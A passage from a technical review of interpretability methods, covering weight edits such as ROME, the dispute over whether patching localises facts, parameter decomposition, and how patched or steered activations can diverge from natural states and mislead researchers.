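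The bias needs the same edit. If it were (1, 2), editing only *W* would leave a coordinate of 2.2 along *u* on every prompt. Other components can also write along *u*. To keep the direction out of GPT-2 altogether, the experimenter has to edit the token and position tables, the output matrices of the attention heads and the MLP in all twelve layers, and the 24 biases that go with those matrices. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists the same matrices but writes vectors as rows, so the projection goes on the right, as *W*(*I* − *uu*ᵀ).

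After these changes, the model computes the same thing as the original model would if the experimenter set the coordinate along *u* to zero at every token, both at the start and after every addition to the embedding. To hold the coordinate at an average value *m* instead, the experimenter adds *m* times *u* to every row of the position table. The coordinate stays at *m* because no later component adds anything along *u*.

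Two details of a model's design can break the match. GPT-2 reuses its token table as the final matrix that produces the logits, so the experimenter has to give that matrix its own unedited copy. Otherwise, the edit will also change how the model computes logits from the last embedding. Some other models, such as Google's Gemma 2, normalise a component's output before adding it to the embedding. This step multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which can reintroduce *u*.

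When a weight edit exactly matches directional ablation, it isn't independent evidence, because the two always give the same result. It also has the same weaknesses, including the risk that zero is an unusual value.

### Rewriting a fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a weight edit to follow up a patching experiment on factual prompts whose subjects they had corrupted with noise. On average, restoring early to middle MLP layers at the subject's last token did most to recover the right answer. They then treated the output matrix of such an MLP as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the subject are a key *k*, and the matrix turns them into a value *Wk* that carries the fact. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), makes the same key produce a new value *v*\*:

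$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*}-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over keys from ordinary text, and including it minimizes the average squared change to other outputs. The added term has rank one, so it always changes the output along the same direction, by an amount that depends on the input. ROME uses gradient descent to search for a *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer.

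Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability ROME's edits achieved. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, edits at layer 6, the default, achieved 99% of it on average. This seemed to show that patching had found where the model stores its facts.

### The dispute over localisation

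Hase and colleagues checked this conclusion one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, such as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and measured how much restoring each group of layers helped recover the right answer. Then they used ROME at nine layers to write in a false answer, such as "Sweden". If the edit replaces a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where patching finds that fact.

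The patching effect did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. Patching also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit.

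This is partly because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for patching to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and patching still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Patching added the most on a task designed to resemble the patching experiment, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

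A successful edit to a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact. Suppose layer 18 adds 8 to the logit for "Spain" and layer 6 adds nothing. An edit to layer 6 that adds 12 to the logit for "Sweden" will change the answer, even though layer 6 never stored the fact. ROME is especially likely to succeed this way, because it searches for whatever value produces the new answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. They admit that this would be surprising, since rearranging a transformer's layers usually ruins it.

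Hase and colleagues think patching may well correctly show where a run carries the information, even if it doesn't show where to edit. Patching also picked out the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that using noise can exaggerate the peak in the middle layers, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by zeroing activations instead. The result also held in GPT-2 XL and on a second set of facts, but all the tests used short English prompts and fairly small models.

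Better evidence of storage would come from removing something the weights already contain and finding that the model loses this fact and little else.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such removable pieces without deciding in advance what they do. It writes each matrix as a sum of many simple parts and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c} w_c r_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

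Part *c* takes the input's coordinate along *r_c* and outputs *w_c* multiplied by that coordinate. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns. Removing a part subtracts an existing term from the sum that makes up the matrix, whereas ROME adds a new term.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) demonstrated an early version of the method on toy models. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to GPT-2 and found parts for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed everything but the token table of a language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

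During training, a second network estimates how important each part is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training pushes these estimates down but requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is weakened or removed. Bushnaq and colleagues try random combinations and use an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination. This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. If one part adds 5 to the logit for "her" and another subtracts 5, removing only one shifts the logit by 5, but removing both changes nothing and would make both look irrelevant.

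The final decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which about 205 matter at a typical token. Some parts span several of the usual units, such as attention heads. For instance, one part of the query matrices in the second layer makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and ablating it sharply reduced that attention in all of them. Ablating one head at a time would have removed only some of this behaviour.

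### Pronouns and brackets

Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model "The princess lost", and it predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. Ablating one part of the last attention layer changed the top prediction to "his". They then looked for a small set of parts that could produce "her" by themselves, with and without the adversary.

| Parts kept | Probability of "her" with all others off | When an adversary sets the others |
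|---|---|---|
| 6, chosen without an adversary | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, chosen with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts are enough to predict "her" only when the rest of the model is off. In that state, they predict it more confidently than the full model does. Their roles are easy to understand, since one path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and another detects the verb. But the adversary could eliminate the answer by switching on other parts of the original model, so those parts also affect the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers chose them without an adversary.

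A similar search on "The prince lost" also found six parts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to the masculine pronoun unless a specific signal overrides it.

Closing a bracket resembles agreement, because the second symbol has to match the first. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating one MLP part lowered this to 0.158, ablating another lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the probability moved to other symbols such as ")". The model still predicted a closing symbol, so the damage was specific to the kind of bracket.

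The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important parts switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A 20-step adversarial search changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, but a 320-step search reaches 40, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts still severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny interference from many parts that barely affect an ordinary run.

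A reader discussing the announcement, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, objected that the method favours parts that are active on few tokens, whereas the most important mechanisms may be active on many. Someone replied that the parts for attending to recent tokens are active almost everywhere, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate several mechanisms that are always active in the same layer.

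### Rewiring an association

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen prompts and leaving everything else in the remainder. They studied two associations that a twelve-layer model about the size of GPT-2 had memorised from Python code. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The method found 248 parts, some of them specific to one of the two prompts. Ablating the parts specific to one prompt erased its completion and left the output on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

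Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the write vectors of two parts, one from each association, and rescaled them to match the parts' usual activity. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", even inside ordinary code. This is better evidence of storage than a ROME edit, because the new answers came from vectors already in the weights and nobody had optimised for the swap. But they tried this on only two pairs of parts, and short memorised strings are an easy case.

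Redundancy is a problem here too, because if either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, training can keep one and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that copies a number by two separate routes, and the decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. To look for hidden backups in the language models, they compared the effect of removing a part from the full model with the effect of removing it when only the active parts are on. A much smaller effect in the full model suggests a backup. They found no sign of backups for the Python associations but found some signs in a larger decomposition of web-styling code.

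The parts also depend on the data, so a part is not a fixed unit like a neuron. In the four-layer model, the two Python prompts activate 1,708 parts of the full decomposition, but the targeted method needed only 77 because it can merge parts that always act together on the chosen prompts.

### The largest model so far

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose one of the roughly 250 matrices in Qwen-3-8B. With 8 billion weights, it appears to be the largest model to which anyone has applied this kind of decomposition. They tie each part to a feature like those of a sparse autoencoder, so that the part is active only when the feature is, and they train the parts to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's. To test whether the parts were interpretable, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out among five text examples, four of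 which activated the same part. It succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% for parts from Bushnaq and colleagues' method and 20% for guessing. Removing the parts linked to one feature also changed that feature selectively, 6.7 times as much as removing random parts did, while Bushnaq and colleagues' method did no better than random.

Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 into parts and returned to the task of choosing between two names. They paired parts by how closely one part's write vector aligned with another's read vector, much as the dose study used alignment between weights to predict how strongly later units respond. Removing one pair from a head known to help with the task suppressed most of that head's usual attention to the repeated name.

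Despite these gains, the parts are less suitable for tests that delete them from the weights. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original matrix and that inactive parts be removable in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Each part only has to help reproduce the matrix's output at the tokens where it is active. Deleting a part from the weights subtracts it at every token, including those where it is inactive and training does not ensure that the original matrix contained it.

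## Edited states that the model never enters by itself

Inferring how a model normally works from its response to an edited state is risky if no input could have produced that state. Suppose adding a "plural" direction to the embedding of "keys" in "The boy with the keys" switches the model's prediction from "locks" to "lock". The edit may have changed the variable that the model ordinarily uses. Or the new embedding may be so unlike anything the later layers received in training that it triggered an unrelated computation that happened to favour "lock". Both could produce the same logit difference.

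Strictly speaking, almost every steered state is one that the model never enters by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this. A model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so at any layer prompts can produce only a finite number of embeddings in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these embeddings gives a point that differs from all the others with probability 1. The proof covers random vectors and the usual kind, the difference between the mean embeddings of two sets of prompts. Even if someone chooses a vector that gives exactly the embedding another prompt would produce, the steered run will differ from that prompt's run at the next token.

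This standard is too strict to be useful by itself. An edit that moved an embedding by a billionth of its length would fail it, even though it would barely affect the later layers. The proof doesn't show how far edited states are from natural ones, or whether the difference affects the later layers.

### Mixing two natural states

Patching, like steering, can put a model in a state it never enters by itself, even though the patched values come from a real run. Copying a whole embedding puts a natural vector at that token, but the vectors at the other tokens still come from a different prompt. Copying only part of an embedding can produce an unnatural vector even at the edited token. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues at Stanford, demonstrates this with a circle.

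Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the natural embeddings of one class fill a circle of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, the source is at (*r*, 0), on the right edge, and the target is at (0, *r*), on the top edge. Copying the first number from the source into the target gives (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

Both original states are natural, but the patched one is 41% further out than any natural state can be.

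Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, the possible values of one coordinate don't depend on the others, so every mixture of two states in the box is also in the box. With any other convex shape, some pair of natural states will give a patched state outside it, though many pairs won't, especially if both states are near the centre. DAS rotates the axes before copying, which changes the coordinates being mixed, but the same argument applies to the new coordinates.

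### Measured divergence

Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence that three common methods cause in real models. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to test sparse autoencoders and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two conditions' average states. They tested DAS on the 7-billion-weight model and the layer from *Interpretability at Scale*, whose version is called Boundless DAS.

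Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural states also differ somewhat, so as a baseline they measured the distance between ordinary natural states and the natural states that the edits were supposed to imitate. All three methods exceeded this baseline. For mean-difference patching, this was true on average across all layers. They stress that this result doesn't make the methods, or the conclusions drawn from them, wrong.

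In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions are from natural embeddings. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the distance was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two sets of natural embeddings. The reconstructions had not been edited, so this distance comes from reconstruction error alone.

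Some researchers now check whether their edited states resemble natural ones. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steered Google's Gemma 3 27B to report more or less confidence in its answers. They measured the differences in angle and length between each edited embedding and its original, then compared these with the differences between natural embeddings at the same token. They concluded that all their edits stayed within the natural variation, but their figures show that only the weaker steering did. At the newline after the answer, the stronger steering turned the embedding by 6 to 7 degrees, while 95% of natural pairs were within about 4 degrees of each other.

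They also made equally large edits at the next token, which had no effect on confidence, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result. But the edits that did affect confidence may still have produced states the model never enters by itself, since an edit can move an embedding by an ordinary distance in a direction that natural embeddings never take.

### Differences that later layers ignore

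Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless when the later computation ignores it. If the next step adds an embedding's two numbers together, for example, changing (1, 3) to (4, 0) makes no difference. More generally, let *B* be the part of the model above the edited layer. A change *v* is in the "behavioural null-space" if

$$B(h+v)=B(h)$$

for every embedding *h* in the set under study.

Harmless divergence can also occur along a direction that the model uses. Suppose one coordinate encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the later layers use only the coordinate's sign. For singular subjects, the coordinate is 5 in long sentences and 2 in short ones. Copying a 2 into a long sentence creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the model still chooses the singular verb because 2 is also positive. The patch therefore doesn't undermine the claim that this coordinate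 controls the verb.

Divergence that leaves the output unchanged can still be a problem for claims about the layers in between, because one component might respond to the unusual state and another might cancel that response. An experimenter may create such a divergence on purpose to confirm that a direction has no effect on the output.

Grant and colleagues propose a practical test for whether an edited state's divergence from natural states is harmless. The experimenter finds the natural states nearest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and projects the edited state onto it. The divergence *v* is the difference between the edited state and its projection. The experimenter then adds *v* to many natural states and counts the divergence as harmless if the output barely changes for any of them. The result is approximate because it depends on which natural states the experimenter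 tries.

### A flip through a silent unit

Divergence is pernicious when it undermines the claim under test, for instance by activating a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues show how this can happen in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes in four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and has three units:

$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\max(0,\;0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\ u_2&=\max(0,\;h_2-0.5)\\ u_3&=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)\end{aligned}$$

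The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Class A has two natural states, A1 and A2, and class B has two, B1 and B2. The average of the A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average of the B states is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class-B state should change the answer to A.

| State | Input | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Score |
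|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the answer to A both times. For B1, it does so entirely through *u*₃, which is zero on every natural input, so the network never uses *u*₃ to classify a natural input as A. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced what normally makes a state class A.

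For B2, the answer changes through *u*₁, which is also active in A1, with the same value. Grant and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including a check for units that are active only after the edit. This check would detect the problem with B1 but miss a subtler one with B2. In B2, *u*₁ is positive only because *h*₄ is 0.5, and *h*₄ is zero in both class-A states, so an ordinary unit can be active for an unusual reason.

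Another of their examples needs no silent unit at all. A network computes

$$y = h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4$$

and its answer depends on the sign of *y*. On natural inputs, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only *h*₃ and *h*₄ matter. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the target, which gives *y* = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, which gives *y* = −1. Copying only *h*₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which *y* = −1. The patch gives the source's answer, which makes *h*₂ look like the variable that determines it. Each number in the patched state occurs naturally, but the combination does not.

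Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. But Rushing and Nanda found partial cancellation in language models, where some neurons normally cancel part of an attention head's contribution. Editing only the head or only the neurons would upset that balance.

### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An edit can also give the expected answer in every test and still cause a different one elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They illustrate it by adding a third class, C, to the three-unit network, along with a number *c* that represents the context. The class with the highest score wins, and class A wins a tie with B:

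$$\begin{aligned}\text{A}&=u_1+u_2+0.5u_3\\ \text{B}&=0.25\\ \text{C}&=u_3+c-1\end{aligned}$$

After the edit to B1, *u*₃ is 0.5 and the other units are zero, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores *c* − 0.5. The network answers A when *c* is below 0.75 and C when *c* is above it. An experimenter who tested only contexts with *c* below 0.75 would therefore see the edit work every time.

Without the edit, *u*₃ is zero and C scores *c* − 1. C has to beat B's constant score of 0.25, so the network never answers C in a natural state unless *c* is above 1.25. (The paper gives the threshold as 1, which is where C's score becomes positive.) The edit therefore makes the network answer C in contexts where it otherwise never would.

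An experimenter who used only the original prompts would not detect a dormant change, even by measuring KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Detecting one requires running the edit in other contexts, such as different sentence types or longer texts. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and check whether an edit's effect depends on context.

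### How often ordinary edits depend on hidden pathways

The examples above are constructed, so they show only that such failures are possible. Liu and Chen (2026) looked for these failures in four unmodified models with up to 7 billion weights in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. The tasks included verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". After each successful edit, they ran the model again and forced the activations of later MLP neurons back into the ranges found on natural prompts with the same answer. If the edit worked by pushing neurons outside these ranges, much of the logit difference should disappear.

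For whole-embedding patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the loss was larger than a typical natural logit difference in at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task.

The low figure is reassuring about pathways like the one through *u*₃, but much less so about combinations like the one with *h*₂, in which every value stays within its usual range. Liu and Chen tested what their method could detect by planting hidden pathways in the same models. It caught 80% to 94% of the false successes when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. The threshold is also high enough that a hidden pathway supplying half of a typical logit difference would not count. Distance at the edited layer cannot replace this method, because it was a poor guide to which successes were false.

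### Keeping edits close to natural states

The simplest precaution is to make smaller edits, for example by using prompts that differ in a single word. Smaller edits also reduce the interaction effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured.

An experimenter can also make the edit and then project the result onto the natural states of the intended class. In the three-unit network, this moves both edited states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the nearest point on the line between A1 and A2. All three units are then zero, so the answer goes back to B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original flip.

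However, the projection also removes the flip for B2, even though that flip came from an ordinary unit. The projected state is the average of the two class-A states, and the network doesn't classify that average as class A. A point between two natural states isn't necessarily natural, so an effect that disappears after projection may still have been genuine.

Luo and colleagues describe the natural states more flexibly. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove random noise from 1 billion embeddings taken from one middle layer of a Llama model. To correct an edited embedding, they mix it with an equal share of noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should resemble a natural embedding while keeping most of the intended change.

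The correction was tested on 500 sparse autoencoder directions in Llama 8B. Corrected edits gave more fluent text than uncorrected ones at the same strength of the intended topic, according to a language model judge. Corrected steering towards three personality traits also gave a better combination of strength and fluency. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical embedding.

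More fluent text doesn't show that the model reached the topic by its normal route, and the method has other limits:

- **One token at a time.** The diffusion model can't recognise a set of embeddings that are natural separately but never occur together in one text.
- **No information about the prompt.** It pulls an embedding towards states that are common in web text generally, which may be wrong for the sentence under study.
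- **Lost detail.** Adding noise destroys information, so the correction can change properties that the experimenter wanted to keep. Correcting unedited embeddings in Llama 8B raised the model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.
- **Cost.** The best diffusion model for the 1-billion-weight Llama had 3.3 billion weights.

A researcher who uses DAS can instead build the requirement into the search. Grant and colleagues add a term called the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they find natural states that already have the intended values of all the variables, and average them to get a target *h**. The added term is

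$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert h'-h^{*}\rVert^{2}-\tfrac12\cos(h',h^{*})$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Minimising it brings the edited state *h′* closer to the target in both position and direction. In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

Another version of the loss applies only to the directions that encode the variables. The test was a synthetic task with ten classes arranged on a grid of two relevant features, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS left an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the relevant features. Training on the new loss alone reduced it to 0.007, with about the same accuracy (99.7% and 99.9%).

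The directions found with the new loss also worked better on classes left out of the search. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. But at the fitted slope, reducing divergence by 0.025, as in the main experiment, would raise accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

The method needs natural examples with exactly the right combination of values. These were rare in the Boundless DAS data, so the researchers had to generate them. Averaging can also produce an unnatural target. If class is the only variable in the three-unit network, the target for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B. Finally, the loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues say that smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

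Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in the later layers instead of the edited one. In GPT-2 with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on those pathways from nearly all to under 5% on the pronoun task. But the penalty failed when they barred DAS from the directions that actually carry the information, and at least 92% of the remaining successes on that task still relied on the planted pathways. They have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

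### What the claim requires

Grant and colleagues argue that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. The claim that adding a vector makes the model write plural verbs is true however the edit produces that effect, but to show that the model uses that direction to choose the verb, the edit must work through the same computation that operates on ordinary sentences. Liu and Chen make the same distinction, and accept that unusual activity may not matter if the claim is only that a subspace is sufficient to control behaviour.

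An impossible state can provide good evidence even for claims about the normal mechanism if the prediction is specific enough. In the Othello-GPT edits, for example, a hidden pathway would have had to compute the rules of the game to produce the right moves for boards that legal play can't reach. A switch from "locks" to "lock" is much easier to produce by accident, because there are only two possible answers.

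Mishra and colleagues warn against assuming that a prompt could have the same effect as successful steering. Claims about what users can do with prompts need separate evidence. If adding a vector makes a model comply with harmful requests, someone with the weights can make it comply, but a customer of a chat service may not be able to. Their proof rules out a prompt that reproduces the steered internal states, but the customer might still get the same text with a prompt that leads to different states.

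A company that used a steering vector to control a product's behaviour would also need it to work in conversations that nobody had tested, and a change that was dormant on the test prompts could appear in any of them.

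## Searched-for edits that succeed by the wrong route

Some edits are taken directly from the model's own activations, such as a copied embedding or the difference between two averages. DAS instead searches for an edit that produces the intended answers. The training loss depends only on the final output, so a direction that works through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use can score as well as one that works through a pathway it does. The search can also adjust many numbers, since a direction among the neurons of one GPT-2 MLP has 3,072 components. A high success rate is therefore weaker evidence when the edit was optimized for success than when it wasn't.

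### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe one way this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They call a direction disconnected if it has different values on the two prompts but doesn't affect anything later, and dormant if it could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching along a direction halfway between them can, because the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction then moves the state along the dormant one.

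Their example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output *y* through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. If the target is *x* = 1 and the source is *x* = 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
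| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the edit adds (2, 2, 0) to the target state, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Editing along the same direction gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, although *h*₂ is always zero in an ordinary run.

MLPs have plenty of room for such mixtures. The output matrix of a GPT-2 MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output.

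### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the task where GPT-2 chooses between two names. Attention heads in the eighth and ninth layers write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads use it later. The ninth layer's MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found it contributes little. They used DAS to find a direction for name order among this MLP's neurons, and another in the layer embedding just after it. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

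In the table, a fall of 100% means the average logit difference drops to zero. For the embedding, the "disconnected part" is the part that doesn't affect where the name movers attend.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer embedding | 123.6% | 54.8% |
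| DAS direction in the embedding | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the embedding direction kept nearly all of it. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers conclude that the MLP direction works through a normally dormant pathway.

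The construction also helps explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME can rewrite a fact in layers that don't store it. Across a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's weight changes with an edit along one direction of neuron activity. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit almost completely stopped working.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

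In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine direction can fail the test, and they use the three-unit network to show it. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

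This counterexample depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the second part to that length makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example is therefore too small to test the method. GPT-2's MLP output has 768 dimensions, enough for the test to distinguish good directions from bad ones.

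The reply's more general point still holds. Natural activity also varies along disconnected directions, so a genuine direction will often have a disconnected part. Such a part is a sign of error only if most of the effect depends on it.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they regard an edit that flips only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They warn that halving a tiny logit difference would count as a 50% fall without changing any behaviour. That concern matters little here, since the average difference was about 3.5 and the edit removed about 1.6 of it. Three components with that effect would together be enough to change the answer.

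Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In it, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts to change GPT-2 XL's answer about a fact. A direction trained on a single pair only has to produce the other answer, so it doesn't test any interesting hypothesis about how the model recalls facts.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues' search flipped 70% of answers in the embedding and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. Both groups also accept that the three-unit network can be described as *y* = *x* − *x* + *x*, in which two of the three routes cancel. They disagree about whether GPT-2's MLP really contains two signals about name order that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues would count such signals as a discovery about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think they are unlikely to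 exist, because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That seems to be the best evidence, since random weights can't contain a mechanism learned in training.

### When a part does more than the whole

The DAS direction in the embedding also had a larger effect than the whole embedding, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Let *w* be the gradient of the logit difference and Δ the source state minus the target state. To a first approximation, patching the whole state changes the logit difference by *w*·Δ, and patching along a unit direction *d* changes it by (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ). Because the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest of the state changes the logit difference in the opposite direction.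 In GPT-2's MLP, the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

For one pair of prompts, the largest effect any direction can have is

$$\max_d\,(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)=\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta+\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between *w* and Δ. If *w* and Δ are perpendicular, the whole patch doesn't change the output, and the best direction is an equal mix of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. In the three-unit network, *w* = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4). The whole patch adds 4 to the output, which brings it to 5, the same as the source's. A search for the largest effect would find the direction that adds 8.3 and raise the output to 9.3.

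DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found similar excesses when they applied DAS to the last layer's embedding. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the DAS direction had three times the effect of replacing the whole prompt. Only a rescaling step and the final matrix come after that embedding, so no later layer could have supplied a hidden pathway. An excess therefore doesn't by itself show that a hidden pathway exists.

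The training objective caused most of the mismatch between the effect of DAS edits and the effect of changing the prompt. Training DAS to match the prompt's effect, using a squared error, brought the results close to that effect across fourteen models. The usual objective also produced effects at sites within the networks where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A map of such results could wrongly suggest that the model stores the property at those sites.

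### Planting pathways to get a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody can be certain which successes are false. Liu and Chen solved this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have between 124 million and 7 billion weights. They tested 1,405,500 edits across 928 combinations of model, task, edited site and other settings. In the agreement task, the model continued prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, it chose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

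Each modified model had 24 extra units in one MLP above the edited layer. A unit computes

$$a=\max(0,\;u\cdot x-b)$$

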